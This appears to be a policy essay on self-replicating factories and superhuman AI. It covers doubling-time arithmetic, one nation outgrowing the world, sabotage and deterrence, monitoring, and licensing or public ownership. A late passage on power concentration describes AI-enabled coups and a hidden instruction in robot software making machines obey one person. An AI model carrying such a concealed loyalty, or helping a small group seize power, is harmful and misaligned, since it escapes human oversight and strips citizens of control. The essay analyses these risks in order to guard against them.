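With yearly doubling, the holder has four units when the rivals begin. If they begin with one unit, as the holder did, the holder still overtakes them, about five months later than before, and ends up with roughly four-fifths of the world's industry. But if they put 1% of their existing industry into copies, they begin with ten units against the holder's four. Both sides then grow at the same rate, so the holder never catches up.

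Factories that double every eight weeks double 13 times in two years. Even if the rivals could convert every factory they own, they would have only an eighth of the holder's capacity.

If capacity doubles every T years, a lead of L years multiplies the holder's capacity by 2^(L/T) before anyone else starts. For a two-year lead and yearly doubling, Binder gets the same factor of four. The holder stays ahead only if this factor is larger than the rivals' advantage in starting capital, so a small company would need either a very long lead or very fast doubling.

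Davidson considered a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI. He generously assumed that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before a competitor catches up. To pass $400 trillion in that time, the capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. If it doubled in about a year, as he estimated, it would reach only $1.7 trillion. Davidson therefore thought the company would probably fall short. He later added that the company's AI might by then be far better than human workers, which made very fast doubling more plausible to him.

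### What extra output is worth in a war

War planners paid for Leontief's input-output tables to learn how fast industry could switch to making arms. Binder argues that military power still depends on industrial capacity, and that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in everything from artillery shells to drones. It would need no workers to make the weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A state with a small population could then have more firepower than a much larger one.

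Greater output may also bring better weapons. According to Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, an economy twice the size of its rival's could have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology. This comparison presumably comes from the past, when economies took about 30 years to double and their technology improved as they grew. It is much weaker for factories that only copy themselves, because doubling their number would produce more of today's drones, not better ones. Binder's yearly doubling also assumes no new inventions. Whoever controlled the factories would have to get better weapon designs from the oracle, although spare factories would make it easier to build and test prototypes.

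Nuclear weapons most clearly limit what extra output can achieve. If a rival launches 1,000 warheads and whoever controls the factories can stop 99% of them, ten still get through. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect that states could protect their nuclear forces well enough to strike back even against a country with far better AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, are less confident, because superhuman AI might invent missile defences that work. The factories could make thousands of these defences, but their controller could not test them against a full-scale attack before one happened.

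Self-replicating factories can't make land or ore deposits, so someone who controlled them in a small country would soon have to put mines, solar farms and more factories abroad, under other governments. Replacing what allies supply would also take time. The companies that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them are spread across the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and Davidson thinks no country could make these chips alone without a large short-term loss of output.

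### Whether one country could outgrow all the others

A country that outgrew the rest of the world could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule. Davidson's argument for this possibility starts from the fact that two economies growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. An initial lead widens only if larger economies grow faster. He expects this after full automation, because more output then pays for more robots and more AI research, which raise the growth rate itself. He models it as

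Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k sets how strongly size affects growth. Two economies might start at sizes 2 and 1, with k = 0.01 a year. At first they grow at 2% and 1% a year. After 45 years their sizes are 20 and 1.8, so the larger is 11 times the size of the smaller, and after 49 years it is 51 times as large. After 50 years the formula gives the larger economy infinite size, so physical limits have to stop the process before then.

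Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest, because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%.

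Cutting off trade would also be costly. Davidson imagines that a sudden break reduces everyone's output to a third of its previous level. Everyone's share of total output stays the same, and an economy that doubles every year recovers the loss in about 19 months. A leader might accept the loss or withdraw from trade gradually.

An alliance also has reason to hesitate because each member would have to trust the others not to shut it out later. If 51 of 100 equal partners can shut out the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold the alliance together, and that the problem doesn't arise inside a single country, whose government can stop a breakaway group.

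The objection he takes most seriously is that technology spreads. Rivals can take apart any robot they can buy. AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and manual workers are. An American AI might direct German workers in German factories to build the first self-replicating robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales.

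In a comment on the online copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader argued that copying the leading country's technology would be too slow to matter. If AI made one country's progress 100 times faster, human engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take its products apart and understand them. A six-month lead could equal 50 years of ordinary military progress. Even a country as small as Israel might outgrow the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

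Davidson answered that the other countries would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing. He conceded that AI six months behind the leader's might be too slow if progress were extremely rapid. He and the reader still disagreed largely about factories, because the reader's scenario needs physical capital to double in less than about three months soon after the AI arrives. At one doubling a year, a six-month lead makes the holder's capacity only 41% larger, which is far too little for a small country to outgrow the world. A large country or an alliance could therefore do so much more plausibly than a small state or a company.

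The country that leads in AI might not be the one that can expand its industry fastest. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect rapid progress in software alone to favour the United States, and perhaps a single company. If progress also depends on building many more chip plants, mines and power stations, they expect China and the Gulf states to play a large part, because they can expand industry quickly. Authoritarian governments might also be able to hold down consumption and invest more.

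### Who could take the factories from the holder

Once the first factory has copied itself, a strike by employees matters less, but a single technician who can issue orders to a thousand factories becomes far more dangerous. Directors and shareholders can remove a company's head. On Tesla's earnings call in October 2025, Elon Musk said he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" without at least a strong influence over it. He worried that investors could vote him out after he had built it.

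Suppliers can demand a share of the profits. Davidson, in an exchange with a reader, gave the example of ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. It could refuse to work with the leading AI company, wait six months and make a deal with the runner-up. The reader thought the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to help build rival machines in less than six months. That seems far too fast, since a chip plant takes years to build even when the machines are available. Suppliers of ordinary metal or motors have much less bargaining power, because the buyer can go to a competitor.

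If the holder rents the oracle from an AI company, that company can see the questions and could learn about the plan before anyone else. It could then cut off access, raise the price or build the factory itself. The reader expected a company with a large lead to keep its best AI for its own use and sell only the second best. Having a complete copy of the oracle on the holder's own computers would avoid this problem, but few AI companies would want to sell one.

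The state where the factories are located can do more than any of these. It can tax them, refuse permits, cut off their electricity or take them over. Davidson expects a government to have very strong security reasons to intervene in a company that is outgrowing the rest of the world, because the company could use its industry to make weapons. The company might resist by lobbying, going to court and trying to make the government dependent on its services.

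Governments already control AI companies in some ways. Binder notes that in 2026 the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a few days after its release because the model was so good at hacking. In China, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the leading AI companies have to assist the government whenever it asks. A factory owner is easier for a state to control than a software company, because a steelworks can't be moved abroad quickly. However, the state would have to act while it could still enforce its orders, because a company that already made most of the country's drones and electricity would be much harder to take over.

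### How soon rivals would notice

Foreign governments can't send inspectors or police, so they have to monitor from outside. AI Frontiers argues that AI itself is very hard to monitor this way. A rival could make a software breakthrough that no satellite can see, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when its R1 model surprised US officials in January 2025. A country could also seem to be racing towards superhuman AI when it is only stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service.

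Factories are much easier to see because they need buildings, roads, power lines and ore. Outsiders would notice if a holder's sites and orders for chips kept doubling. The table shows how much time rivals would have left before the holder in the earlier example matched the rest of the world.

| Doubling time | Rivals notice at 1% of world industry | Rivals notice at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 6.6 years | 3.2 years |
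| Eight weeks | 53 weeks | 25 weeks |
| Ten days | 66 days | 32 days |

If the factories doubled every year, rivals would have time to negotiate, stop selling parts or build factories of their own. A government that spent two months arguing over the evidence could be too late to respond if the factories doubled every ten days.

### What sabotage could achieve

A rival might try to destroy the factories. If an attack destroys a fraction f of the holder's capacity and the rest keeps copying itself, the holder is set back by log₂(1/(1 − f)) doublings. That is one doubling if the attack destroys half the capacity, and 3.3 if it destroys 90%. Destroying 90% therefore delays the holder by more than three years if capacity doubles every year, but by only 33 days if it doubles every ten days. The attacker would have to strike repeatedly, or hit something the factories can't replace, such as the only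 chip plant. An attack before the first copy could destroy everything, but the holder would still have the design and the experience of building it.

Threatening sabotage might work better than attacking if the threat persuaded the holder not to start. In 2025 Hendrycks and two co-authors proposed such a system for AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would warn one another that they will disable any AI project that looks like a bid for total dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, because the sabotage comes before the rival has the weapon.

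According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a threat requires states to draw red lines that others understand and can monitor, and to be able and willing to act when someone crosses one. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that there must be a stage of progress at which outsiders can still intervene, and that intervening must prevent the dangerous result.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI development meets these conditions. It advances in small steps, so no single step obviously justifies an attack. A state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the work elsewhere. It can also threaten to retaliate, and in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

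Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line need not be exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would lead to nuclear retaliation, and nobody has used one to take down its power grid. Rivals could also start with minor sabotage to show that they are serious. A state that kept going would still have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would slow it down.

A limit is easier to define for self-replicating factories than for AI development. A state could announce that it will not tolerate a foreign factory network that builds complete copies of itself beyond a certain size, and satellites and trade records would help it check. But attacking a network that crossed the limit would be harder to justify. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most governments see training an AI as legitimate and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Governments would probably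 object even more to bombing factories that make cars and solar panels. If capacity doubles only once a year, rivals would be more likely to respond with trade restrictions and factories of their own than with missiles.

### Rulers who need neither workers nor soldiers

The holder might also use the factories to gain power over people at home. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers of petrostates, who live on oil revenue, can already ignore the public, and often do. He writes that every state could end up like this if machines did all the work and fighting.

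The comparison with oil states is useful but doesn't settle what would happen. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions can survive new wealth. But even an oil state needs people to serve in its police and army, and their refusal to obey has ended many regimes. A government with an automated army would not face that risk.

This might also make it easier for a small group to seize power. Davidson discusses such AI-enabled coups in the Cognitive Revolution interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. In his essay on outgrowing the world, he suggests that a group that had seized power could use obedient AIs to run the government and the economy, so it would need far fewer willing officials. It could also block trade that helped other countries catch up, which a democracy with competing companies would find difficult. If the group controlled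 the factories, it could build its own robot security forces. A hidden instruction in the robots' software to obey one person would have the same effect without a visible takeover.

Current rulers might not benefit from the factories. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud points out that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the industrial revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created. Kings who had held absolute power became figureheads. A government that let a private owner build the factories could lose power in a similar way.

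*Liberty by Design* argues that new laws alone would not restrain a government that uses superhuman AI, because the people who oversee and enforce the laws would be too weak without AI of their own. That seems right for factories as well, since a parliament can't supervise thousands of automated plants if only the executive has the software to understand what the plants are doing.

### Why the gains might spread anyway

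The same technology could also weaken large powers. Hammes argues in *Technological Change and the Fourth Industrial Revolution* that advances such as 3D printing, robotics and AI will spread military power to smaller states and groups. If many of them can make capable drones, a large industrial lead may not be enough to control territory. His argument is most convincing for cheap weapons. A small state that can print drones may still be unable to build a chip plant, and it might need one to keep up with a rival whose factories copy themselves.

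If the oracle's holder has competitors, the income could spread to others. Companies selling equally good AI have to keep their prices low, and Davidson thinks the German companies that supply factories and workers might then keep most of the profit. The German government could tax whatever was made in Germany, no matter who owned the robots. If only one company had the AI, it could charge much more and refuse to help customers copy its technology.

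Rapid growth also makes wealth easier to share. Binder calculates that an economy could reinvest only half its output and still double every 20 months, as could the goods it supplies to people. He thinks everyone in the world could have the living standard of a wealthy American within about a decade of full automation. But people can live comfortably without any say in how the factories are used, as citizens of some rich oil states do now. To have power as well, they would need votes, enforceable property rights or some control over the machines.

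### Licences, public shares and international inspection

A government could require a licence for each new factory, or for any network above a certain size. It could enforce this by controlling access to things the factories can't easily do without, such as grid connections, land and advanced chips. Licensing would work best at the start, when the network still imports its chips. But it would give the officials who issue the licences a great deal of power, so a country worried about coups might require approval from a court or parliament as well.

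Public ownership would give people a claim on the output even if nobody needed their labour. If the public owned a fifth of the first factory and of everything descended from it, then after ten doublings it would own the equivalent of about 205 of the 1,024 factories. Alternatively, private owners could give the public one in every five new factories they build. The public's factories would copy themselves too, so after ten doublings the public would own about 65% of the total. Either arrangement is much easier to agree on before the first doubling than after the tenth, when the owner might be strong enough to refuse.

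International oversight would need inspectors whom rival states trust. Hendrycks and Khoja propose checking where AI chips are and having AI help inspect data centres. Inspectors could probably check factories more easily than data centres, by comparing the factories' electricity use and deliveries of ore and chips with what the owner has declared. States might then agree on a maximum rate of expansion instead of a complete ban. They would still have to decide how to respond to a country that expelled the inspectors.

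Binder doubts that restraint would last. If one US state banned the robots, a neighbouring state would welcome the factories and the income. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industry. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from getting the robots and the AI. In its summary of an interview with him, Forethought says competition would make a low-growth agreement unstable. If capacity doubled every year, a country that stopped expanding for five years would have one thirty-second of the capacity it could have had.

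This is a strong argument against a permanent ban that depends on goodwill, but a weaker one against a temporary limit. As long as only a few companies can make advanced chips and the machines that print them, a few governments could deny them to anyone who broke the agreement. That would stop working once a network of factories could make its own chips, or had stockpiled enough to keep doubling for several years.
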